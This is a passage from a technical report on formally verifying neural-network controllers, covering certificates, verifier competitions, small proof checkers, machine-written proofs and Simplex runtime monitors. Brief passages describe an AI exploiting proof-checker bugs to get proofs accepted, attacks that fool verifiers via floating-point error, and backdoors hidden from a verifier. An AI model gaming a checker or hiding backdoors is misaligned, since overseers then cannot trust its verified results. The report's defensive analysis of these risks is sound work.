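This can take a very large number of cells. For the controller that always pumps strongly, with the certificate V(x) = 3⁵⁻ˣ and a target of level 9 or higher, K_π = 0 and K_f = 1, so the allowance is 2K_V r. V is steepest at level 0, which gives K_V ≈ 267. The expected drop is smallest just below level 9, at about 0.0016. The radius r must therefore be about 0.000003 or less, and a uniform grid needs nearly 1.5 million cells for a single tank. Most of these cells are unnecessary, because V is steep only near the bottom and its drop is tiny only near the top.

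Thom Badings and colleagues reduced this waste with logarithmic certificates, where a network learns to output log V instead of V. In the example, log V has the same slope everywhere, about 1.1, and the logarithm of the expected next value is always 0.143 below log V(x). The same argument then needs only 70 cells. The gain grows with the required probability. For a probability of 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 to a million between the start and the unsafe region, while log V rises only from 0 to 13.8.

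A better theorem also helps, because a proof that needs a smaller λ can use a flatter certificate. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) improved the bound that a reach-avoid supermartingale gives. Suppose V falls on average by a factor γ < 1 at every step, and the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state. Then V/γᵗ, where t counts the steps, is still a supermartingale, and it is at least λ/γᴺ when the system fails. By Ville's inequality, the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ, where the older bound was 1/λ. For the reservoir, N = 5, γ ≈ 0.867 and λ can be 243, so the bound falls from 0.41% to 0.20%, compared with a true failure rate of 0.098%.

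### The Nine Rooms experiment

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on a simulated agent that must cross a square building of nine rooms, from one corner room to the opposite one, without touching a wall. The state is the agent's two-dimensional position, and random noise disturbs every step.

They first applied the loop from their 2022 work to the whole journey, but it produced no guarantee. The reinforcement-learning controller trained for the journey occasionally hit a wall, and the loop timed out without repairing the controller.

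Žikelić and colleagues' new algorithm, CLAPS, splits the journey into trips between rooms and trains a separate controller and certificate for each. For every trip, it spends up to four hours searching for the highest success probability that the loop can prove. It then multiplies these probabilities along each route and picks the route with the highest product. The loop proved lower bounds for nine trips, from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best route took three trips with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, so the whole journey has a proven success probability of at least 33.0%.

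The proof guarantees a success rate of only 33.0%, though the true rate is probably much higher, since the controller's plotted trajectories never touch a wall. Splitting the task made a proof possible, but each extra trip multiplies the bound by another number below 1. The choice of route also matters, because the simplest one, through the bottom right room, could not be verified within the time allowed.

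### Bounding a network's output by hand

A Lipschitz constant summarises a whole network in one number. Many verifiers instead calculate bounds for each region separately, by following the possible values through the network layer by layer. A small controller with two hidden units shows how. It sets the power u of the pump from the level x:

h₁ = max(0, x − 2), h₂ = max(0, x − 4), u = 3 − h₁ + h₂.

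The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, is the usual building block of the networks that verifiers handle. The power is 3 up to level 2, falls steadily to 1 at level 4, and stays at 1 above that. Suppose the specification requires a power of at least 0.5 at every level from 0 to 10.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 8, and h₂ between 0 and 6, so the power is at least 3 − 8 + 0 = −5. This bound is sound but useless, because it combines the largest h₁, which occurs at level 10, with the smallest h₂, which occurs only at level 4 or below.

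Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on x. On this range h₁ never rises above the straight line 0.8x, which joins its values at the two ends. From below, h₂ is at least a(x − 4) for any slope a between 0 and 1. Choosing a = 0.8 gives

u ≥ 3 − 0.8x + 0.8(x − 4) = −0.2.

The terms in x cancel, and the bound improves from −5 to −0.2, which still does not prove the claim. Other slopes give worse bounds, such as −1 for a = 1.

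The verifier can now split the problem in two at level 4, where h₂ switches on. Above level 4, both units are active, so u = 3 − (x − 2) + (x − 4) = 1. Below level 4, h₂ = 0 and h₁ is at most 0.5x, so u ≥ 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Both halves meet the required minimum of 0.5, which proves the claim. With interval bounds alone, the verifier would have to cut the range above level 4 into 12 pieces.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound for a region, discards the region if the bound proves the claim, and otherwise splits it and tries again. It can split the inputs, as the grid does, or split on whether a hidden unit is on or off. A ReLU network is linear once every unit is fixed on or off, so the method eventually reaches an answer, but this may take a long time because n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Units whose input has the same sign throughout the region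 need no split.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the main international competition in both 2025 and 2026, combines these ideas. It finds good slopes by gradient ascent and works on many regions in parallel on a graphics processor. A technique added in 2025 discards parts of regions early. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it can cut the total running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

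### ACAS Xu and the 2026 competition

The field's oldest common benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It consists of 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter and scores five possible turn advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Four properties are checked on every network and six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. When researchers introduced the benchmark in 2017, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

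Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Many of these problems now take about two seconds. However, the properties concern single decisions, such as which advisory a network gives in a certain kind of encounter, and none bounds the probability of a collision.

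Thirteen tools took part in the competition. On its main set of 3,373 problems, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, or 94%. Another entrant, SuperSimple, uses linear bounds and a search for counterexamples but never splits a problem into smaller ones, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives an idea of what branch and bound adds.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by SuperSimple |
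|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov functions for a drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 92 of 186 |
| Power-flow predictions for electricity grids | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 | 17 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
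| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 33 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for a classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Image problems usually involve checking whether slight changes to one picture can alter the network's answer, and some of the problems for the large classifier allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers contain operations that straight lines approximate badly. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, and every case the tools settled for these networks was a counterexample.

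The two smallest sets matter most for AI controllers. In both, the designers merged the controller, the certificate and the system's dynamics into one network so that an ordinary network verifier could check the certificate conditions. One set has 12 safety certificates, each of which must hold over the entire bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12, proving six valid and six invalid. SuperSimple found the six invalid ones but could not prove any valid ones. In the other set, which concerns a drone, α,β-CROWN and a newcomer, Vibecheck, each proved 68 claims and refuted 12, while no other tool proved any.

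These are strong results for certificates of realistic form, but they cover only systems with at most six dimensions and no randomness. The drone's dynamics are also modelled by a small network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proof applies only to that approximation.

Vibecheck came second overall, settling 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Eight of the thirteen tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, but Vibecheck gave none. Some of those errors were faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs.

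A false proof is also harder to catch, because the organisers penalise a claimed proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It scored full marks, but the designers of that set had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the score is weak evidence that ACT's proofs are correct. For safety-critical use, a verifier should produce evidence that a separate program can check, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

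### Value functions as certificates

Training a certificate network takes time, but reinforcement learning often trains a similar network already. Many of its algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the total discounted reward a controller can expect from each state. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Abate and colleagues proved in 2026 that, with the right rewards, this function yields a Streett supermartingale, the certificate for behaviour that never ends.

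A Streett condition on a pair (A, B) requires the system to visit B infinitely often if it visits A infinitely often. In the first of two designs, the controller receives a reward of 1 at every step it spends in B, or in a region from which it will never visit A or B again. The maximum total discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ), and the certificate W is this maximum minus the value function.

It works because a reward gains value as it comes closer. Suppose the system will certainly arrive, in n steps, in a region where it earns 1 forever. Then

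W = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹,

and each step removes the last term. W falls until it reaches zero on arrival. Abate and colleagues give the example of a number that starts at 100, halves at every step with a little noise, and must settle between −1 and 1 without ever falling below −1. It arrives within seven steps, so W falls by at least γ⁶ per step on the way, or 0.94 if γ = 0.99.

The theorem assumes that the controller satisfies the specification with probability 1 and that the expected time to the next reward from states in A is bounded. The fair-coin casino, where that time is infinite, has no such certificate. Developers must also know where the system will never visit A or B again. The second design avoids this requirement by rewarding visits to B, penalising visits to the rest of A, and discounting only at those steps. The reward must be large enough relative to the penalty. With a discount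 factor of γ = 0.99 and an expected number of at most seven penalised steps before the system reaches B or stops incurring penalties for good, the reward must be at least 8.4 times as large as the penalty.

The experiment used a maze on a 20 × 20 grid where the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise slips sideways. For each of eight specifications, Abate and colleagues took one controller that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. Both designs produced valid certificates for all eight controllers that satisfy their specifications with probability 1. The check rejected the candidate certificates for the other eight, even where the controller met its specification 83% of the time. PRISM, an established model checker, confirmed the probabilities.

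A computer can solve for the value function exactly in a maze this small, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not test the practical proposal to use learned value functions, which contain errors. If a learned function is wrong by up to e at each state, the expected change from one step to the next can be wrong by up to 2e, and the check may fail unless W falls by more than that. With γ = 0.99 and a goal 1,000 steps away, W lies on a scale from 0 to 100 but falls by only about 0.00004 at the first step, so the learned function would need to be accurate to within about 0.00002. With γ = 0.999 and the same goal, the error could be at most 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, which is a much milder requirement but still demanding. Abate and colleagues leave neural networks and continuous states to future work.

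*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also connects certificates to value functions. It defines a certificate as any function that never exceeds the true probability of reaching the target safely, and derives such functions from equations like those for expected reward. One version suits black-box environments, where the learner can observe what happens but has no world model. Learning is easier in this setting, but without a world model, nobody can verify that the equation holds at states the learner never visited.

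### Neural model checking

The same loop can verify computer hardware, where a typical temporal-logic requirement is that every request eventually receives an answer. A chip has finitely many states, but 64 one-bit memory cells already have about 18 billion billion combinations, so a model checker that checks them one by one would take too long.

*Neural Model Checking* (2024) proves such requirements with a neural ranking function. The verifier runs the chip's design alongside an automaton that would pass through certain states infinitely often if the requirement were violated. The ranking function must never rise, and it must fall each time the automaton passes through one of those states, which rules out a violation. For a chip that counts down from 1,000 before it answers, the counter's value could serve as the ranking function.

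The learner trains the network on simulated runs of the design. A solver for logical formulas then searches for a state and next state at which the function breaks its rules. The networks are tiny and quantised, with weights drawn from a limited set of values. The solver can therefore treat their arithmetic as operations on bits, like the rest of the chip, and rounding errors do not arise.

The method scaled better than traditional symbolic model checking on a range of designs in SystemVerilog, a standard language for describing chips, even though the final check took most of the computing time. The paper describes it as the first successful use of neural certificates for model checking temporal logic. Researchers have also used neural certificates to prove that programs terminate. Digital designs suit the approach because the design file is itself a complete world model, which a water network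 or a hospital lacks.

### Where the loop breaks down

**Dimension.** The logarithmic certificate for the reservoir needed 70 cells. At the same resolution, a grid has 4,900 cells for two tanks and 118 billion for six. Checking a million cells per second would take about 33 hours for six tanks and about 90,000 years for ten. Continuous noise adds more computation, because the verifier must also bound an average over every possible disturbance.

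Branch and bound avoids a uniform grid by concentrating computation where the bounds are tight, but the worst-case computation still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Verifiers can handle the competition's networks with thousands of inputs because they check only a small neighbourhood of one input point, whereas a certificate must hold across all the states that the system might reach. An electricity grid has far more than six state variables, and the competition's power-flow problems cover only small changes to given load patterns.

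A verifier may reject a valid certificate because its bounds are too loose, and how loose they are depends partly on how the network expresses its function. One set of competition problems includes networks that the program ReluSplitter has rewritten. The rewriting leaves the output unchanged for every input but makes more hidden units undecided. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 problems in the set, but several weaker tools settled fewer than half. Two controllers that behave identically can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, which is a good reason to consider verification during training.

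Retraining on a counterexample can break a condition somewhere else, and there is no general guarantee that the loop of training and checking will end. Žikelić and colleagues say that their algorithm may return no controller. A timeout is also hard to interpret. Suppose a designer wants the reservoir to fill safely with probability 99.95%. No controller can achieve this, since even constant strong pumping fails once in 1,025 attempts. The loop would keep producing counterexamples until somebody stopped it, but it might do the same for an achievable target if the network was poorly chosen. The developers therefore have to guess whether more training, a larger network or a finer grid would help.

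A controller that is easy to verify may do its job less well. In the reservoir, pumping strongly at levels 1 and 2 and cheaply above them leads to failure 3.4% of the time, which meets the 5% limit. If the verifier could only prove a bound 1.5 times the true rate, it would report 5.1%, which is over the limit, and the designer would have to pump strongly at level 3 as well. The true failure rate would fall to 1.3%, but the town would pay for extra pumping that the 5% limit doesn't require.

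Image classifiers similarly lose accuracy when they are trained to be easier to verify. For the 2026 competition, one of the organisers trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with methods designed to make proofs easier. The more accurate of two networks classified 85.4% of test images correctly, compared with well over 95% for ordinary training. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved for 60.3% of the images that slight changes to the pixels could not alter a correct answer, and ran out of time on another 14.3%. A narrower network classified 83.5% of images correctly, but the verifier completed the proof for 66.0% and ran out of time on 6.6%.

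The wider network may be the more robust of the two, since its share could reach 74.6% if every undecided case held, against 72.6% for the narrower one. A developer who needs a proof would still choose the narrower network. Performance doesn't have to drop, though. Jin and colleagues reported that Trainify matched the rewards of ordinary training on six classic control tasks, but those tasks are small enough that a coarse grid loses little.

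## Small trusted checkers and machine-written proofs

Network verifiers are large programs that their developers optimise for speed, and as the 2026 competition showed, they sometimes give wrong answers. Proving a verifier correct would remove the doubt, but in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) consider this close to infeasible for a mature verifier. They instead have the verifier record evidence for each answer and check that evidence with a much simpler program.

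### Answers that come with evidence

A certifying algorithm returns an answer along with data that make it easy to check. Suppose a water company wants to divide its pumps into two maintenance groups so that no two neighbouring pumps are ever out of service together. If a division exists, the program returns the two groups, and a checker confirms that no two neighbours are in the same group. If none exists, the program can return a ring of neighbouring pumps containing an odd number of pumps. The groups would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. The checker only needs to count the pumps in the ring and confirm that each is next to the following one.

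When a network verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to confirm, because it covers infinitely many inputs.

As in Dalrymple's gatekeeper, nobody has to trust the program that searches for the evidence, so developers can replace it with a stronger AI without auditing the new model. But a stronger AI is also better at finding mistakes in the checker, and training may reward it for any proof the checker accepts. Lean, a widely used proof checker, has a small core called the kernel that decides whether to accept a proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that people who discuss new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model could have exploited a bug in the kernel. A separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs.

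Evidence can also come from an interactive proof, in which the checker sends the prover a series of challenges, often chosen at random, and accepts the claim only if the replies pass its tests. A false claim may pass by luck, but more rounds make this less likely. The limit on the probability of false acceptance holds for every prover strategy, including deliberate deception. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker that certifies its results interactively. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a related idea, Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed verifier questions a trained model about each of its answers.

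### From a solver's record to an accepted proof

The small reservoir controller described earlier has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x − 2) and h₂ = max(0, x − 4), and sets the pump's power to u = 3 − h₁ + h₂ at level x. To prove that u is at least 0.5 at every level from 0 to 10, a solver assumes that u is below 0.5 at some level and derives a contradiction on each side of level 4.

- Up to level 4, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at least 0, so u + h₁ − h₂ is less than 0.5 + 2 − 0 = 2.5. By the definition of u, it must equal 3.
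- Above level 4, h₁ − x = −2 and h₂ − x = −4. Subtracting the first equation from u + h₁ − h₂ = 3 and adding the second leaves u = 1, which is not below 0.5.

The solver records the split, the facts about h₁ and h₂, and the multipliers for the equations, which are 1, −1 and 1 in the second case. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution. The solver can therefore justify every branch it rules out with a short list of numbers, and the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

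SMT solvers, which decide whether formulas that combine logic with arithmetic can be true, write such records in standard formats. Ammann names two of them, Alethe and LFSC, among the certificates that the programme's modelling language should be able to express. An Alethe proof is a list of steps. Each step states a formula, names the rule that justifies it and refers to the earlier steps it uses. In simplified notation, the first case above becomes:

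1. u < 0.5 (assumption)
2. h₁ ≤ 2 (from earlier steps)
3. h₂ ≥ 0 (from earlier steps)
4. u + h₁ − h₂ = 3 (definition of the network)
5. Contradiction (linear arithmetic, from steps 1 to 4)

The arithmetic step also lists the multipliers, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. Alethe has a fixed set of rules, and a checker must implement each rule used in the proofs it checks. LFSC keeps the rules in a separate file, where small programs carry out any calculations. One LFSC checker can therefore check proofs for many kinds of problem, but the rule file becomes part of the trusted base.

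The network verifier Marabou produces a similar record. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a tree whose branches correspond to the solver's splits. Each node lists the bounds the solver deduced there, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers. The checker starts at the root and confirms that each split covers both the on and off states of a hidden unit. It then recalculates the deduced bounds and checks that the multipliers at every leaf produce a contradiction. The checker needs no code for choosing splits or solving equations, which makes it much simpler than Marabou.

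The original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. On proofs from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance benchmark, the new checker was about 150 times slower but took less than 40 minutes on every example tried. It also has a faster mode that accepts some parts of a proof without checking them, so users need to know which mode produced a verdict.

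By 2024, Desmartin and colleagues had a version of the checker called Imarabou, with a certified core. They had used Imandra to verify that if the multipliers at a leaf pass the check, the equations and bounds there have no solution. They had also proved some properties of the code that walks through the tree, but not yet that the whole checker is correct.

An accepted Marabou proof still relies on the unproved parts of the checker, on Imandra, and on the compiler and arithmetic library used to run the extracted code. The proof file also contains the equations and bounds that are supposed to describe the network. The checker establishes that those equations have no bad solution, but someone must separately check that they describe the right network.

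Checking a proof can also take a lot of computation. The tree has a leaf for each case the solver ruled out, so if the search goes through exponentially many cases, there are exponentially many leaves to check. In 2023 Desmartin and colleagues knew of no other network verifier that produced proofs.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

A checker that uses floating-point arithmetic could accept a contradiction that does not exist. A leaf of a Marabou proof shows a contradiction when a certain upper bound is negative, and rounding can make a bound of zero negative. For example, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 is 0 in exact arithmetic but about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the standard 64-bit floating-point format. Desmartin and colleagues had not found a real proof on which the C++ checker failed for this reason, but they planned to look for one.

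Researchers have found that neural network verifiers can give wrong results. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found slightly altered images that a network misclassified, although a verifier had declared that no such alteration could change the network's answer. They also constructed networks that made a second verifier return wrong results. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a network so that a verifier misses it.

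Attacks like these work because the order of operations can change the result when numbers differ greatly in size. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ equals 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 equals 1. If a verifier adds the terms in one order and the deployed network adds them in another, a signal can be lost during verification but present in use. This is unlikely to happen by accident in a network with ordinary weights, but it matters more for Safeguarded AI, where the developers don't trust the AI that produces the controller.

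A careful verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding errors cannot make a false claim pass. The deployed network also rounds, and developers can allow for this by proving a slightly stronger claim than they need. The small reservoir controller has a wide margin, since its power never drops below 1 and the specification requires only 0.5. Some certificates have almost no margin. For the value function with a goal 1,000 steps away, the first drop is about 0.00004, only five or six times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 100, so rounding in a multi-layer network could easily hide it.

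### The verified network and the deployed one

Besides rounding, translation between file formats may make the network that runs differ from the one that was verified. Most verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX, so developers must first translate the network they trained. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations do. When they looked, its documentation described convolution, the basic operation of many image classifiers, in one sentence without any mathematics. Two programs can therefore compute different results from the same file without either being clearly wrong.

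VNN-LIB, the usual language for stating the property to verify, has no formal definition either. It also requires users to describe the bad behaviour rather than the good, which invites mistakes. Suppose a controller runs two pumps and must keep each one's power at or above 0.5. The bad behaviour is that the first pump *or* the second falls below 0.5. A user who writes "and" will get a valid proof that the pumps are never both below 0.5, but one could still fall below it alone. Such errors are hard to spot in a long file, and Cordeiro and colleagues give an example where one line of mathematics becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

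The code around a network can also keep a proof from applying. If the reservoir's controller was trained on levels divided by 10, its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the verifier will cover only that range. If an engineer later connects a sensor that reports the level undivided, most readings will fall outside the range and the proof won't apply to them. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between a property of the network's numbers and a property of the physical problem. Two newer languages help with parts of this. CAISAR translates one specification for many verifiers, and Vehicle can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the larger program in Agda, a proof assistant.

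Someone who receives a proof from another organisation also needs to know that it concerns the system they have. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and points to work on supply-chain security and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the private data behind it. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file would confirm that the weights match, but it wouldn't cover the sensor or the surrounding code.

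### Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries

For conventional software, developers can avoid many of these gaps by proving properties of the machine code that runs. Until recently, this took experts years of work. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, calls formal verification too expensive for almost everyone. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The company's Frontier Red Team did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

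The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. The team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. A test tries only some of the possible inputs, but the specification requires the program to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points.

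This choice of specification was clever because maintainers had already decided which parts of their libraries to test and what counted as failure, so nobody had to write 123 specifications from scratch.

Claude proved the claims for programs compiled to RISC-V, an instruction set much simpler than those of most laptops and phones. Rocq, a long-established proof checker, verified the proofs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions took around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. A sound checker removes the need for human review, which would be impossible at this length.

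Verifying compiled code also removes the compiler from the trusted base. Compilers have many bugs, as Keles notes, and a proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler translated it correctly. Programs in different languages compile to the same instruction set, so one mathematical model of the processor covers them all.

A program that can crash cannot be proved crash-free. While building the proofs, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and prepared fixes for them. Some of the errors had gone undetected for years.

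Two smaller projects proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To test this description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and known edge cases caused all the differences.

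The 239 results cover only the chosen entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of RISC-V and Linux. They do not cover multithreading, dynamic linking (where a program loads shared libraries as it starts) or hardware faults. A library that never crashes can also still return wrong answers or leak a password. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors, with dynamic linking and a different standard C library, glibc. The proofs therefore don't directly cover those copies, although the bug fixes help everybody.

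### Proofs for x86, Signal and Python

The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have started verifying programs for x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof that covers every run of a program linked with glibc, from start to exit. The start-up code alone makes this much harder than on RISC-V. It calls a text-comparison routine that takes 14 instructions in the simpler C library on RISC-V and 316 in the version that glibc selects for the chosen processor. The proof assumes one specific processor and a single thread, and allows the program to crash before its main part begins. It still depends on static linking, so it closes only part of the gap that Anthropic described.

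Google DeepMind has proved much richer properties than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read past messages. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and autonomous agents searched for the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and cover unmodified machine code for 64-bit ARM, the kind of processor in most phones.

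Chaudhuri and colleagues put the trusted part, the specifications and the processor model, at about 26,000 lines. Each trusted line supports some 250 lines of proof. That ratio is excellent, but 26,000 lines is still a lot for people to audit, and one wrong line might make a theorem meaningless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce.

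In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions line by line in Lean and prove theorems about the rewritten versions. By November 2026 they had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and had 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The theorems apply to CPython itself only where the Lean versions match it, and Andrews and Zhang check this by testing each version on tens of thousands of inputs. This method is good for finding bugs, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a proof about the machine code.

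### Why learned controllers are harder

The programs in these projects are conventional code, mostly written by people who had reasons for each part. For example, a loop stops at the end of a buffer because a programmer compared a counter with the buffer's length, and an AI that reads the code can turn this reason into a step of a proof. The weights of a learned controller's neural network come from gradient descent and contain no such reasons, so a verifier usually has to go through cases. A model that is better at writing proofs doesn't necessarily reduce the number of cases.

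The properties to be proved also differ. The software that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. Claude could probably prove that this software never crashes, and the proof might hold for any weights of the right size. It would then also hold for a controller that always pumps cheaply and leaves the town without water 11.6% of the time. A proof that rules out this controller needs a model of the reservoir with the right probabilities. For compiled code, by contrast, the manufacturer's description of the processor supplies most of the world model.

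Machine-written proofs could still help learned controllers a lot by shrinking the trusted base around them, meaning the software that must be assumed correct. The proof checker, the program that runs the network, the code that scales the sensor readings and any simpler backup controller are all conventional software. For example, present models could probably prove the parts of Imarabou that remained unproved in 2024.

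### The proof infrastructure in the 2026 thesis

Proofs on this scale need different tools from the ones mathematicians use. In the revised programme thesis, Ammann proposes a database that many AI agents can use at the same time to write and check proofs. ARIA had set aside £18m for adapting AI models, but moved the money to this database and the programme's other tools. Ammann compares the ambition to that of the relational model, which dates from 1970 and which most business databases still use.

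Today proofs are usually stored as text files. The proposed system would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, so an agent could look up, for example, which certificates depend on a given pump. It would keep every version, including failed attempts, and would require a proof for some changes. It would store a theorem only after the checker had accepted it, and after a change it would recheck only what the change affects.

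Each agent would work on its own copy and merge its changes later, so many agents could explore different proofs without waiting for each other. But merging can invalidate a certificate. In the reservoir example, suppose one agent adds the certificate (2/3)ˣ for cheap pumping, which is valid if the water rises with probability 0.6. Another agent learns from new measurements that the probability is 0.58 and corrects the world model. Each copy is consistent, but in the merged version the certificate's expected next value is about 1.017 times its current value, so it is no longer valid. An ordinary version control system would merge the changes without reporting a conflict because they are in different files. Ammann's design would report which condition had failed. An agent could then replace 2/3 with 0.42/0.58, which raises the bound on the probability of failure, starting at level 5, from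 13.2% to 19.9%. The certificate for strong pumping doesn't depend on the corrected probability, so it doesn't need to be rechecked.

Ammann also wants checking to run in parallel and close to the model that proposes the proofs, since an agent that waits minutes for each result can't try many ideas. These features make it harder to keep the checker small. If the database misses a dependency, it will keep listing an outdated certificate as valid, so the code that tracks dependencies becomes part of the trusted base. Rechecking the complete proof with a simple, separate checker before anyone deploys the controller would be a sensible precaution.

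The database would store neural certificates alongside their world models, and would also keep counterexamples from failed attempts for later searches to use with the certificates. Ammann expects checking such certificates to take far less computation than finding them. That is true of (2/3)ˣ, but checking a neural certificate over all states often takes more computation than finding it, and it requires a full network verifier. Storing only the network would leave the verifier, a large and sometimes faulty program, in the trusted base. If the database also stored a record of the verifier's splits and multipliers, such as the one Marabou produces, a small checker could confirm the result.

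## Runtime verifiers that switch to a backup controller

If a designer cannot prove that a neural controller is safe, they can sometimes still use it with a runtime verifier that switches to a backup controller when necessary. Only the verifier and the backup controller then need proofs.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. An unverified main controller proposes actions, a verified backup controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running.

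*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast but unverified program first tries to sort a list. A verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

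A physical action is harder to check because nobody can undo it, and there may be no way to tell whether it was the right one. Sha's rule allows any action from which the backup controller could still recover. Checking only that the next state is safe would not be enough. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

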